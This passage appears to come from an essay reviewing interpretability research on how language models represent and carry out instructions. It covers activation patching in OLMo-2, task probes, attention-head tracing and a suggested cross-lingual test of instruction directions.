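Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, followed this process in OLMo-2 before and after tuning. They used pairs of instructions that call for different answers to the same query, such as stating an animal's colour or whether it can fly. They copied the activations from the instruction's last token into a run where the model saw only the animal. This made the right answer rank higher, so the token carried a usable summary of the instruction. Copying activations from two layers at once often improved the rank by more than the layers' separate effects added together. Methods that change one component at a time could therefore miss part of how a model represents an instruction.

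The base models had these summaries too. A linear probe was over 98% accurate at identifying which task an instruction described, both before and after tuning. But this test, like the response-ranking test, isn't very demanding, because different wordings of an instruction about flying still share a topic.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues then traced how information travelled from the summaries to the answer in the 1-billion-weight models. In the earliest layers, the models used nearly the same attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, for most of the instructions compared. In later layers, the heads differed by task. They propose that the summary selects which circuit handles the query, and that tuning gives it this role. The evidence for shared early processing is fairly thin, because it comes mainly from comparing charts of a few tasks. The similarity figures they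 report are between two settings of their tracing method, not between two tasks.

If they are right, models use common machinery to read instructions and separate machinery to carry them out. Even the reading stage isn't uniform. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) found that describing a task and giving examples of it engaged different but partly overlapping sets of attention heads.

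Hypothesis (a) doesn't require a single mechanism, since many specialised circuits could together follow almost any instruction. But a general mechanism would make success on a truly new constraint easier to explain, and the evidence for one is much weaker than the evidence for shared content. The experiments on compliance and steering also used English prompts, even when the instruction was to answer in another language. A more direct way to answer Leike's question would be to find a direction for an instruction in English and test whether it has the same effect when the whole prompt is in Swedish.
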